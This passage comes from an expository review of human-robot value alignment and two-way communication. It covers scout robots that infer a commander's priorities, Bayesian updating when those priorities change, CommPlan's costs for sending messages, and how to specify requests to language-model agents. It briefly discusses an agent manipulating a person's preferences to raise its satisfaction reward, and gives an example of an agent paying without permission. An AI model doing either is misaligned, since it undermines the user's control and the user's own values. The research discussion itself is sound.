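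The most drastic agreement would let the automation take control away from the pilot. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues imagine a lone pilot approaching Washington who switches off the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than thirty seconds away. The automation warns the pilot and calculates the point of no return. If the pilot does nothing by then, it locks the controls and corrects the course. The dispatcher can hand control back to the pilot.

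Gao and colleagues wanted protection against a suicidal pilot but did not say how a system would recognise one. In this case the system needs only the aircraft's position and the boundary of the restricted airspace, so it doesn't have to recognise a suicidal pilot. Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose a looser rule that lets the automation act if the pilot deviates significantly from the flight plan "without a plausible explanation". To apply that rule, the automation would have to understand the pilot's explanation, and the pilot cannot give one through the sliders.

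## Robots that infer a commander's values from feedback

The operator of NASA's planner has to know which slider to move and how far. A robot could instead propose a course of action, note whether she accepts it, and infer her priorities from her answers. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this in a game with three simulated robots. The paper uses "values" to mean only how much each goal matters to the player in one mission. Unlike the two cordon-and-search robots, these robots use the player's answers to decide where to go next.

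### The scout game

The player is the commander of three robot scouts that have to find a safe way across a 20-by-20-tile map. Most of the tiles are unknown at first, and a scout has to get close to a tile to find out what it holds. The commander sees what the scouts have discovered but can't steer them.

The team has four other goals on the way: to save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore as many tiles as possible, and collect gold bricks. These goals compete, since every detour for gold takes time. Before the game starts, the commander receives one of seven sets of percentages showing how much each goal matters. Four sets have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except gold. The robots don't know which set the commander has, so they start by giving each goal 25 per cent.

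In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it makes a new plan based on the team's revised estimate of the commander's values and doesn't ask again in that round. If it asked again, the commander could keep rejecting routes until it proposed the one she wanted, which would amount to driving it by remote control. The scouts make proposals only when they need to, so that they don't waste the commander's time.

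Yuan and colleagues varied how much the scouts explained. In the proposal-only group, a scout only proposed a route, such as the blue line on the map. In the brief-explanation group, it also said what the route was good for, such as being "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The full-explanation group also learned what the route would sacrifice and how the robots' estimate of the commander's values was changing. Sharing that estimate is robot-of-human transparency in Lyons's sense, because it shows the commander what the robots believe he or she wants.

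### How the robots learn from a yes or a no

The robots compare plans by a weighted total over the four goals, much as NASA's planner compares airports. They then treat the commander's answers as evidence about the weights. They assume that she is more likely to accept a proposal the more it helps with the goals she cares about, but that she sometimes gets it wrong:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βA*))

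Here *A* is the advantage of including the proposal in the team's plan over leaving it out, according to the robots' current weights. The number *β* says how reliably the commander is supposed to notice that advantage. If *β* is zero, she answers at random, and if it is very large, she never makes a mistake. After each answer, the robots adjust the weight on every goal:

change in weight = *η* × *β* × (answer − P(accept)) × (effect of the proposal on that goal)

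The answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *η* sets the step size. The further an answer is from what the robots predicted, the more it changes the weights.

In an invented example, a proposal improves the time score by 0.4 and lowers the exploration score by 0.2. With all weights at 0.25, its advantage is 0.05, and if *β* is 10, the robots predict that the commander will accept with probability 0.62. She rejects it. With *η* at 0.05, the weight on time falls by 0.12 and the weight on exploration rises by 0.06. The weights no longer add up to 1, so the robots add the same small amount to all four. The final weights are about 0.14 for time, 0.33 for exploration, and 0.27 each for bombs and gold, which rose even though the commander said nothing about them.

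The robots then take a second step, because they assume that a helpful commander is trying to teach them. Someone who calls her coffee warm implies that it isn't hot, or she would have said so. Similarly, a commander who answers three yes-or-no questions chooses one of eight possible combinations over the other seven. The robots calculate how each combination would have changed their weights and assume that she chose the one that brings them closest to hers. Since they don't know her weights, they use the result of the first step instead. If the first step went in the wrong direction, the second will probably take them further that way.

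All three groups played with the same learning method, so the experiment can't show whether this second step helps. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022) reports separate tests with a cooperative teacher, in which a learner that accounted for being taught learned much more than one that didn't.

The robots would learn most by proposing routes when they can't predict how the commander will respond, but a string of such proposals would make them look unsure and hide what they currently believe about her values. Yuan and colleagues therefore have them propose the best plan according to their current estimate of those values. If the commander cares about bombs and all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, she can tell at once that the robots have misunderstood her.

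### What each side learned

The players were students at two University of California campuses who took part online for course credit. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. Yuan and colleagues removed another 13 as outliers, which left 45 in each group.

They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the four goals across all six pairs. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The article gives the results of the statistical tests but not the sizes of the changes, so the *d* values below are calculated from the test results. Each *d* is the average change between the start and end of the game divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

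| Group | Tau between robots' estimate and commander's values | Improvement in robots' estimate (*d*) | Improvement in commander's estimate of the robots (*d*) | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 20.8 min |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 22.5 min |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 32.3 min |

The robots used the same learning method with everyone, but they learned much more from commanders who had seen explanations. The differences appeared by a quarter of the way through the game, when the type of explanation accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the robots' accuracy, compared with about 15 per cent at the end. People gave the robots more useful answers when the robots made their reasons clear. This is the best evidence so far for the claim behind the Dynamic SAT model that the two directions of communication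 depend on each other.

The brief explanation worked about as well as the full one for this purpose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail either overloaded people or wasn't needed to choose among eight combinations of answers. A player could also have just matched words. If her panel shows that time matters most and the scout describes its route as good for saving time, she can accept without looking at the map.

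The robots still didn't learn the values very well. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the robots put about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means 60 per cent. Yuan and colleagues write that a quarter of the way through, the robots in all three groups had correctly ranked the importance of "at least 60%" of the goals. If that figure refers to pairs, guessing would have got 50 per cent right.

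The robots' accuracy also levelled off at about that point, after roughly four of the 16 or so rounds in an average game. The way they chose proposals may explain this. Once they had discovered the dominant goal, their routes probably suited the commander well enough for her to accept them, and the robots could learn little from repeated acceptances about whether she preferred gold or exploration. Not knowing this may not matter much if she cared little about either.

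Tau only compares rankings, whereas the robots plan with the weights themselves. Suppose the commander's weights are 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, and the robots estimate 28, 26, 24 and 22. Tau would be a perfect 1, but the robots would give up her main goal for the others far too readily.

Participants also regularly used four sliders to estimate what the robots believed the participants' values were. The proposal-only group was no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. Accuracy levelled off three-quarters of the way through the game for the brief-explanation group and halfway through for the full-explanation group. At the end, the full-explanation group was much more accurate than the proposal-only group (*d* = 1.10) and moderately more accurate than the brief-explanation group (*d* = 0.47).

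Some of this improvement could have happened without participants understanding the robots any better. A participant who assumed that the robots had learned her values could set the sliders to her own percentages every time. Her score would then rise as the robots' estimate approached those percentages, and the estimate came closest in the groups with explanations. This can't easily explain why the full-explanation group scored higher than the brief-explanation group, because the robots learned about equally well in both. But the full explanations described how the robots' estimate was changing, so they gave participants part of the answer.

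Games with full explanations also lasted almost ten minutes longer than games with brief ones, for about the same number of rounds and no clear gain in what the robots learned. The extra time may be worth it if the commander has another reason to know what the robots believe, such as deciding whether to leave them unsupervised.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that participants had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake. The answers changed what the robots did, but it is unknown how much this helped the mission. Although the game computed a score weighted by the commander's values, Yuan and colleagues don't compare the groups on it, and they leave for future work whether better alignment improves the team's performance.

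### When the priority changes

The commander's values stayed the same throughout each game, but a supervisor's priorities can change, as on the supply run. A robot that has learned the old priorities may be slow to detect the change. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, explains why.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the supply robot considers only two possibilities, that its supervisor's priority is safety or that it is speed, and thinks them equally likely. It proposes a risky route. It expects her to reject the route with probability 0.9 if she wants safety and 0.2 if she wants speed. She rejects it, so the probability that she wants safety is now:

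(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

After a second rejection, the robot's estimate of the probability that the commander prioritizes safety is 0.95. Then the troops run short of ammunition, and her priority changes to speed. She starts accepting risky routes. The robot assigns this a probability of 0.1 if she prioritizes safety and 0.8 if she prioritizes speed. The middle column of the table shows the robot's estimate.

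| Answer to a risky proposal | Probability of safety if the robot assumes a fixed priority | Probability of safety if it allows a 10% chance of change before each answer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rejected | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rejected | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| *(priority changes to speed)* | | |
| Accepted | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Accepted | 0.24 | 0.08 |

After the first acceptance, the robot still rates safety as the more likely priority, so it would keep to the safe track when the commander wants it to hurry. After ten rejections, it would take eight acceptances before the robot rated speed as more likely. A robot that assumes its commander's values are fixed treats all its past observations as evidence of what she wants now, so the longer it has served well, the harder it is to redirect.

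A simple remedy, shown in the last column, is for the robot to allow for a one-in-ten chance that the priority has switched since the last answer. A single acceptance is then enough to make speed the more likely priority. But this also makes the robot easier to mislead. If the supervisor still wanted safety and had pressed the wrong button, this robot would have taken the dangerous road, while the one in the middle column would have carried on as before.

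The table also assumes that the robot keeps proposing risky routes. If it proposes only routes that fit its estimate of the supervisor's preferences, as the scouts do, it will stop offering risky ones once it is confident that she prefers safety. It would then have to learn about the change from her rejections of slow routes. If the robot has a slider or some other way to take her input, she could avoid the delay by telling it that speed now matters more.

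Yuan and colleagues' robots keep a single set of weights and adjust it after every answer, rather than using Bayes' rule in this way. If the adjustments stayed the same size, a long history would slow later changes less. The robots would still need several answers to move from one dominant goal to another, and the experiment didn't test how many.

### A human who knows the goal and a robot that has to learn it

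In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this kind of problem a general mathematical form, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward formula and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer the formula from an expert's behaviour. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the formula.

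Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a conference paper from 2026, restate the definition. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ, the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ, and both receive the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

The symbol *θ* stands for the human's preferences, such as the weights on the scouts' four goals. The human knows *θ*, but the robot has only a belief about it, a probability for each possible value, which it updates by Bayes' rule when it sees what the human does. Both try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

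Sharing the reward gives each side a reason to communicate. The robot gains by learning *θ*, because its reward depends on it. The human gains by teaching, even if that means acting differently than she would alone. For instance, she might reject a slightly risky shortcut that she would otherwise accept, to teach the robot that safety comes first. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) builds on this by having the human teach and the robot interpret her actions as teaching. Both have to do so, because a robot that looks for a lesson in every answer may read too much into her answers if she is only judging each proposal on its merits.

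Good teaching also requires the commander to know what the robot currently believes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) warns that people may find this too hard to track, and proposes that the robot tell them. The scout game supports that proposal, since the robots learned least when they explained nothing.

Li and colleagues add an estimate of what the human thinks the robot believes. In their simulations, the human and the robot could come to agree about the robot's belief while the robot was still partly wrong about the human's preferences. A supervisor may therefore read the robot's display correctly and see that it has misunderstood her, but this won't correct the misunderstanding unless the robot can infer her actual preferences from her next action.

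Li and colleagues define *θ* as static. A designer could add rules for how preferences change, as in the last column of the table above, but the basic version has the same lag as the robot in the middle column. The basic version also assumes that the human knows *θ*, which was true in the scout game only because the commander could read it off a panel.

### Answers that the robots misread

People don't always give consistent feedback. They get tired, misread the map, or reject a route and accept a nearly identical one ten minutes later. The scouts' formula allows for mistakes by treating answers as partly random, but the scouts can still infer the wrong values if people make more mistakes, or different ones, than expected.

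Suppose the supply robot's supervisor is too busy to look at its proposals and answers at random, rejecting five and accepting five. Her answers reveal nothing about her priority, but the robot now puts the probability that she wants speed at 95 per cent, because it treats each acceptance as stronger evidence for speed than each rejection is for safety. A display that reported "supervisor's priority: speed, 95 per cent" would give no hint that anything was wrong.

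Li and colleagues varied how reliably their simulated humans chose the best action. When the choices were too random, the robot's belief kept swinging. With more reliable choices, the human and robot came to agree about the robot's belief, after about 80 steps in the most reliable case and 260 in the least reliable one that worked. The robot learned the preferences better from a moderately reliable human than from an almost perfect one. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans are less inclined to act in ways that teach the robot. All the simulated humans followed the kind of decision model the robot assumed, so the simulations can't show how it would cope with people who don't.

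Yuan and colleagues tested people, but they excluded as outliers 13 participants whose alignment scores were unusually low or high at any point in the game. Alignment was the main outcome, so this could have removed people because the robots failed to understand their answers. The differences between the groups are probably too large to depend on these exclusions, but the average accuracy may be somewhat overstated. Others could use the deposited data to recalculate the results with everyone included.

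Even a careful person may act in a way that the robot's model doesn't predict, because she knows more or less than the robot assumes. Schaefer and Roy (2018), in *Quantifying human decision-making*, studied this kind of variation as a step towards two-way communication between people and robots. Thirty people played an online game in which they guided a figure around a 14-by-14 grid and moved boxes to their targets, with more boxes at harder levels. The researchers compared how people planned their paths with known and with unknown information, so that a robot could eventually use a realistic model of human choices. They warn that a mismatch between such a model and what people do can damage trust, and that explicit communication may be the only way to repair it.

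To infer a person's preferences from her path, a robot has to know what information she had. Someone who walks the long way round a room may like that route, or may not know where the box is. The scouts' formula assumes that the commander can tell how each proposal would affect the four goals. In the proposal-only group, she had to judge this from a coloured line on a half-explored map. If she rejected a route because she didn't realise it would save time, the robots inferred that she didn't care much about time. On this view, explanations improved the robots' learning partly by giving the commander the knowledge that the formula assumes she has.

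Like the operator who avoided an airport because its runway lights were out, a commander may have reasons outside the four goals. If she rejected a route because a bridge had collapsed, the scouts would change their plans everywhere, even where there is no bridge.

### Values that people bring themselves

Participants commanded the scouts using values that the game assigned and they could not change. This let Yuan and colleagues check the robots' estimate against a known answer, which they couldn't easily have done with the participants' real preferences. But it also made the participants' task easier, because they didn't have to work out what mattered to them or discover halfway through that they had been wrong.

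It also makes inference look less necessary. The commander could see the correct percentages and used sliders to record what she thought the robots believed, but the robots ignored those settings. The same sliders could have sent them her values in a few seconds, more accurately than sixteen rounds of accepting and rejecting. Yuan and colleagues defend limiting the robots to feedback as realistic, since human needs can be too varied to program in advance and people and machines may represent values differently, but both sides in the game used the same four goals. Inference is more useful when people can judge a particular proposal but can't put numbers on their priorities, and no one in the game was in that position.

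Other researchers have tried to use people's own values. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, present a system that talks with users to help them reflect on what a value means to them, then learns their individual definitions. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the human and the robot each have their own reward formula, neither of which is the true one. The robot updates its estimate of the person's preferences using Bayes' rule after each action the person chooses. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, the researchers have no true formula to check the robot's estimate against, so they measure trust and team performance instead.

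One of Yuan's co-authors, Zilong Zheng, later worked on household robots. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) propose a framework to help robots equipped with language models respect both a person's preferences and the physical limits of the task. They developed a set of everyday household activities to test it. The robots learn from feedback that includes direct instructions, so people can say what they want as well as react to what the robot does. The paper extends the general idea to new tasks but does not repeat the scout experiment.

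A more fundamental objection is that the robot may change the values it is trying to learn. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's expectations and objectives change in response to what an agent does, so the agent shouldn't treat them as fixed. It proposes that the agent keep an estimate of the person's state of mind, including trust and satisfaction, and consider how its actions will affect that state. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to win back a user's confidence. The paper offers this as a direction for research. Its only experiment was small and preliminary, and found that people judged a robot as more competent when its driver had been told to drive it competently.

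Tsoi and colleagues recognise a danger in their proposal, which is that an agent rewarded for a person's satisfaction can increase its reward by changing what satisfies her as well as by serving her better. The scout robots had a mild version of this incentive. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction with the proposals and explanations, and the system used the ratings to choose the wording of later explanations. The ratings didn't directly affect the robots' estimate of the commander's values. But a commander who likes an explanation may be more willing to accept the route proposed with it, and the robots would treat her acceptance as evidence that she had already wanted that route.

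## Deciding when a message is worth its cost

The scouts put three proposals to their commander in each round, even late in the game, when they probably learned little from her answers. A robot could instead work out whether a message is likely to help enough to justify the interruption. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents a method for this called CommPlan, which decides if, when and what a robot should communicate while sharing a task with a person, and chooses the robot's movements in the same calculation.

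### A shared kitchen

In their test task, a person and a robot arm prepare four meals, each with a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person takes ingredients from a pantry, assembles the sandwich at one of two cooking stations and wraps it at the matching wrapping station. The robot fills the cups, one at each of the four stations. The two can't work at the same station at once, so one may have to wait for the other.

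The robot knows that the team should finish quickly and avoid collisions, but not where the person will go next. This is a much smaller gap in knowledge than the supply robot's, which was about what its supervisor wanted.

The robot can send six messages of three kinds. It can tell the person where it is going, ask "Where are you going?", or tell her at which station to make the next sandwich. She can say where she is going, in reply or unprompted, but she can't tell the robot that the juice can wait. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) added robot speech to a model of how willing a person is to adapt to the robot. Unhelkar and colleagues consider that method the closest to theirs, but it handled only one kind of message at a time.

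### Predicting the person

CommPlan treats the person's next destination as hidden, so the robot keeps a probability for each place she might be heading and updates it as her hand moves. To learn how people choose destinations and move between them, the researchers recorded three people doing the task without communication. They used twelve recordings to train the model and three to test it.

Since no robot spoke in those recordings, the researchers added the effects of messages by hand. They assumed that a request about the next sandwich affects the person only when she is at the pantry, where she complies with a fixed probability. If the robot announces its destination, she avoids that place with another fixed probability. She has a 90 per cent chance of answering a question, and the answer the robot receives has a 90 per cent chance of being right, which allows for misheard speech. She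 also has a 1 per cent chance of volunteering her destination. If that applies to each of the robot's 0.3-second planning steps, she would do so about every 30 seconds.

Unhelkar and colleagues acknowledge that they set the response figures by rule of thumb and used the same ones for everybody.

### Pricing a message

The cost of a message depends on *t*, the number of seconds since the robot last spoke:

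cost = *a* × *b*^(1 − *t*/*h*)

The cost of another message falls for the first *h* seconds after the previous one, then stays at *a*. In the kitchen, *a* is 1, *b* is 15 and *h* is 3, so a second message costs 15 points immediately after the first, about 6 after one second, 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds onwards. The robot also loses points for every moment the task lasts and for collisions, so it can weigh a message against the delay it might prevent. If it announces a plan, it gains points for following the plan and loses points for breaking it.

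The formula discourages sending many messages in a short time, but it assigns a question the same cost whether the person is idle or halfway through wrapping a sandwich. Developers can assign different costs to different messages, for example a higher cost to commands than to suggestions. Unhelkar and colleagues call the modelling of these costs "crucial but under-explored".

CommPlan chooses between speaking and moving with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Every 0.3 seconds, the robot updates its probabilities, compares its 13 actions, including the six messages, and picks the one with the best expected total, counting the effects on later steps. The model has about 31 million states, so the robot searches only part of it each time.

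As in the bridge example, an answer is worth having only if it could change what the robot does. Decision theorists call the expected gain from an answer the value of information. *HARPS* (2021), a planning framework for robots that search for targets with human help, also uses a POMDP to weigh this value. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) uses a simpler condition that lets an agent tell another a fact only if the other believes something different. This prevents redundant messages but still allows messages about disagreements that affect neither agent's next move.

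In a session that Unhelkar and colleagues describe, the robot expected that it and the person would get in each other's way, so it began by asking her to make her next sandwich at location 2. She went there, and it didn't repeat the request. Later it announced the same plan twice while filling the cup at location 4.

### Fifteen people and three robots

The researchers recruited 15 people on the MIT campus. Each did the task twice with each of three robots, in an order that varied between participants. One robot used CommPlan, one never spoke, and one followed hand-written rules. The rule-based robot asked a question when every destination had a probability below 35 per cent, announced each new activity, and made a request if it predicted a conflict while the person was at the pantry. It also left three seconds between messages.

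| Robot | Average task score | Average time | Messages from robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

Scores closer to zero are better. CommPlan's score was significantly better than the silent robot's (p < .05) and the rule-following robot's (p < .01). The differences in time (p = .11) and in participants' ratings of the collaboration were not significant.

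The score seems to cover only the task, with no deduction for messages. A deduction would make little difference if the messages were well spaced, since five or six of them would lower the score by five or six points.

Most of the improvement probably came from fewer conflicts over space. If the score only subtracts points for time and collisions, each second subtracts at most about 2.7 points (236.4 divided by 88.4). The seven seconds that CommPlan saved compared with the silent robot would then account for at most 19 of the 56 points it gained, and the rest would have to come from fewer collision penalties. Unhelkar and colleagues don't report the time and collision penalties separately.

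The comparison with the hand-written rules also tests more than the timing of messages. The rule-following robot chose its movements with a planner that didn't account for how its announcements would affect the person. That may be why it scored slightly worse than the silent robot. A fairer comparison would use the same rules for sending messages, but with a planner that accounts for their effects.

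The paper also doesn't report how many of the messages were questions, how often people answered, or whether an answer changed the robot's next move. CommPlan's advantage could have come entirely from telling people where it was going and where they should go. The researchers could have measured what people's answers contributed by running CommPlan without its question or by making it ignore the answers. Several participants may have noticed how little they could say, since the final survey found a preference for more "communication back and forth".

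### When asking pays

The same reasoning applies to priorities, as an invented example shows. Suppose the supply robot reaches a fork and guesses what its supervisor wants. A wrong guess costs 30 seconds of backtracking. A question costs 4 seconds, which is roughly how long people took to answer the robot in the second cordon-and-search experiment. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, guessing costs 30*p* seconds on average. Asking costs 4 seconds, provided that the answer is always correct. So asking pays when:

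30*p* > 4, or *p* > 4/30 ≈ 0.13

If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of error, guessing wastes an average of 3 seconds, and it should guess. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average rises to 6 seconds and it should ask. A coding agent with an unclear request faces the same trade-off.

Now suppose the supervisor is busy on the radio, so an interruption counts as a loss of 12 seconds, or the mistake can't be undone, so it counts as a loss of ten minutes.

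| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor free, mistake reversible | 4 s | 30 s | 13% |
| Supervisor busy, mistake reversible | 12 s | 30 s | 40% |
| Supervisor free, mistake irreversible | 4 s | 600 s | 0.7% |
| Supervisor busy, mistake irreversible | 12 s | 600 s | 2% |

An irreversible mistake is far worse here than interrupting a busy supervisor. The 600-second figure is a judgment, though, and if lives are at stake, designers may prefer to require confirmation whatever the probability.

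The robot may also have a safer option than guessing. Suppose taking the road is a mistake that can't be undone if she wanted safety, while taking the track when she wanted speed wastes only 30 seconds. If the supervisor is free, the robot should ask her when the chance that she wants safety is between 0.7 and 87 per cent. Above that, it should take the track without asking. If she doesn't answer, it should take the track whenever the chance is above about 5 per cent, even if she probably wants speed.

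Unreliable answers raise the threshold. In CommPlan's figures, one question in ten gets no answer and one answer in ten is wrong. If the robot follows any answer it gets and otherwise keeps to its guess, it loses an average of 4 + 30(0.1*p* + 0.09) seconds by asking. This raises the threshold in the first row of the table from 13 to about 25 per cent.

The robot can justify asking at a lower level of doubt when it can reuse the answer. If the same priority decides the next three forks, and guessing it wrong means getting all three wrong, a wrong guess wastes 90 seconds and asking is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 4.4 per cent. A question about priorities can therefore justify a longer interruption than "Where are you going?", which settles only the next move.

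All these thresholds depend on the robot's own estimate of *p*. In the previous section's example, a supervisor who answered at random left the robot 95 per cent sure that she wanted speed. With a threshold of 13 per cent, that robot would not ask.

### People who stop answering

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, studied what happens when a robot often asks for help. Eight volunteers spent about an hour each driving a small robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer. The robot asked them, for example, whether it could drive through a gap or how fast it should go. The researchers triggered some questions with false sensor readings and repeatedly asked participants to explain their actions. The study shows how people reacted to the questions, but not whether the questions improved the driving, because the researchers did not measure performance.

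Repeated questions annoyed people most. The robot asked for a new safety limit whenever its battery voltage fell too low, and because the voltage fluctuated as the robot turned, the same question kept appearing. One participant compared the question to spam and ignored it. Another got three questions in quick succession while steering through a narrow passage and stopped answering until the robot would not move. Fong and colleagues concluded that human assistance is a limited resource.

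CommPlan's formula doesn't account for the possibility that each question makes the person less willing to answer the next. Its penalty for a message returns to the minimum after three seconds, and the chance of an answer stays at 90 per cent however many questions the robot has asked. If her willingness does decline, a trivial question may leave the robot without an answer it badly needs later. To allow for that, a planner would have to track her patience as well as her destination.

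Interruptions also affected people's answers. When the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit, two participants set it as high as they could to avoid being interrupted again. Another raised it only slightly and expected the robot to ask again later. A robot that inferred values from these answers would conclude that the first two cared little about overheating, when they mostly wanted to avoid more interruptions.

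### Supervisors who wait for the robot to ask

Participants gave the robot driving commands throughout, but they hardly ever asked it questions. They could ask how it was, how it was progressing with the current command, and what its system status was. Nobody spent much time asking, and only one person asked more than once. Several said the interface already made it obvious when the robot had finished or failed. One never asked because he expected that "anything important would be asked by the robot".

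Fong and colleagues suggest that such a system may need only commands from the person and questions from the robot. This may be right for an hour of driving in a laboratory, with eight people and little at stake. But none of the three questions participants could ask let them find out why the robot had done something or what it thought they wanted, so their lack of interest in asking is weak evidence about whether people would use a better way to question the robot.

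The finding is still a problem for any model that relies on the human to intervene. In the Dynamic SAT model, the supervisor may step in at any time, but she first has to notice a reason to. If the robot is silent because it is confident, and she takes its silence as a sign that all is well, nobody will correct the robot when it is confident but wrong. CommPlan could make this worse by cutting questions that might have revealed the error.

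People do intervene when the system presents them with a decision. NASA's operators moved the planner's sliders without being asked, but they were looking at a recommendation and had to choose an airport. A supervisor who only monitors a robot faces no such decision.

Before a move that is hard to reverse, designers could have the robot announce the assumption behind it, such as "Taking the road because speed matters most". The supervisor needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong, so this takes less of her time than a question, though her silence might also mean that she missed the message. The robot could also occasionally ask a question when it is sure of the answer, to check its confidence. If it is wrong in three out of ten cases where it claimed to be 95 per cent sure, its designers know that it is applying its threshold to the wrong probabilities.

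### Before and after the task

People often use automation because they have too much to do, so they may be least able to absorb its explanations when it is doing the most. Miller, a human factors researcher, therefore argues for "displaced transparency", which moves much of the explanation to planning before the task and review afterwards, when the supervisor has more time.

On the supply run, the supervisor and robot might agree in advance that it will take the road, or the track if there is shelling. If the robot then sends the message "on the track", she knows both where it is and that shelling is the reason. If the radio fails, she can still use the plan to estimate where the robot is. Afterwards they can review why it stayed on the road for so long, and she can change the rule for the next run. Miller's approach requires an agent that can discuss a plan before starting, record its reasons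 and use what people tell it in the review.

Planning ahead also takes time, which is wasted if the events it covers never happen. If a question takes 4 seconds in the briefing and 12 during the mission, asking it early saves time on average only if the chance of needing the answer is above a third. That threshold should be lower if there may be no time to ask later, and higher if an early answer may go out of date. The briefing could have covered shelling in general, but nobody could have said then that the troops would be able to wait until evening.

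The evidence for Miller's proposal is indirect. A meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 people (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) found that debriefings improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. Debriefings can help people learn from each other, but a robot benefits only if someone has built it to use what people say in them. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that people's trust in an automated vehicle fell temporarily after malfunctions and requests to take over, and that information given beforehand could prevent this. This supports explaining a machine's limits early, but the information went only from the machine's side to the person. The REFLECT project, summarised on the website Inknowvation, proposes tools for spreading such information over design, training, planning and debriefing.

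Holder, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, take in the whole life of a product. They divide it into six stages and make recommendations for each, including these:

| Stage | What designers and their colleagues should do |
|---|---|
| Conceptual design | Study the users' work and list what information the person and the agent each need |
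| Hardware, software and interface | Make transfers of control clear and decide how far each side can query the other |
| Marketing and sales | Avoid staged demonstrations that raise false expectations |
| Training | Use data from the users' own site and show them where the system fails |
| Operation | Let users explain disagreements and pass their feedback to the developers |
| Updating | Explain how a new version will affect the team's performance |

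Holder and colleagues' approach requires much more of an organisation than CommPlan does. CommPlan's developers need a model of the task, some recordings of people doing it and a set of costs, whereas this approach needs sales staff, trainers and engineers to cooperate for years. Holder and colleagues also offer a different kind of evidence. They write as practitioners, drawing on experience, published research and some unpublished drafts, and report no experiment comparing a team designed this way with another. Such an experiment would be hard to run because the stages affect each other and take years.

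Their account does show how a supervisor's correction can matter even if the agent can't act on it at the time. If an image-recognition system labels a flagpole as a person, a user can report it and the developers can retrain the system. Retraining suits a fault that every user would want fixed, but not a priority specific to one mission. If a supervisor favours speed because troops are short of ammunition, the robot needs that instruction within minutes, and an update that made every robot favour speed would be a mistake.

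Updates can also make what people have learned about a robot out of date. A supervisor who has worked with a robot for months may know when it will choose the road, but a new version may choose differently. Holder and colleagues report that users often accept updates on "blind faith" or have to compare performance by hand, which takes more work. They suggest letting users run both versions side by side or return to the old one. For the supply robot, that could mean rerunning last month's route choices with the new software and showing the supervisor which ones changed.

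## Language-model agents: stating intent, answering questions and editing the plan

When Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested a chat box for IMPACT in 2018, they doubted that an agent would reliably understand what the operator typed. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, have since made such a chat box far more practical. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and users tell it what they want in ordinary words. A supervisor who wants a route that avoids a village during a funeral can now say so, even if the interface has no slider for it.

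Supervisors can also leave things out more easily when they instruct a language-model agent. NASA's planner had a weight for every factor, whether or not the operator touched the sliders. A language-model agent has no such list to fill in, and it will start work on almost any request, even one with very little detail.

### What a request has to contain

Suppose a woman wants an agent to book her a train to a meeting. A complete request would cover four things.

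| Part of the request | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get me to Leeds on Thursday in time for a meeting at noon |
| Preference | I'd rather not change trains, even if a direct train costs more |
| Limit | Don't spend more than £80 |
| Permission | Choose the train yourself, but ask me before you pay |

The agent can weigh a preference against other things, so it may book a journey with a change if the direct trains are full, but it can't treat a limit that way. Permission covers what the agent does rather than the result. If the agent finds the perfect train for £60 and pays without asking, it has done something she told it not to do, even though she got the journey she wanted.

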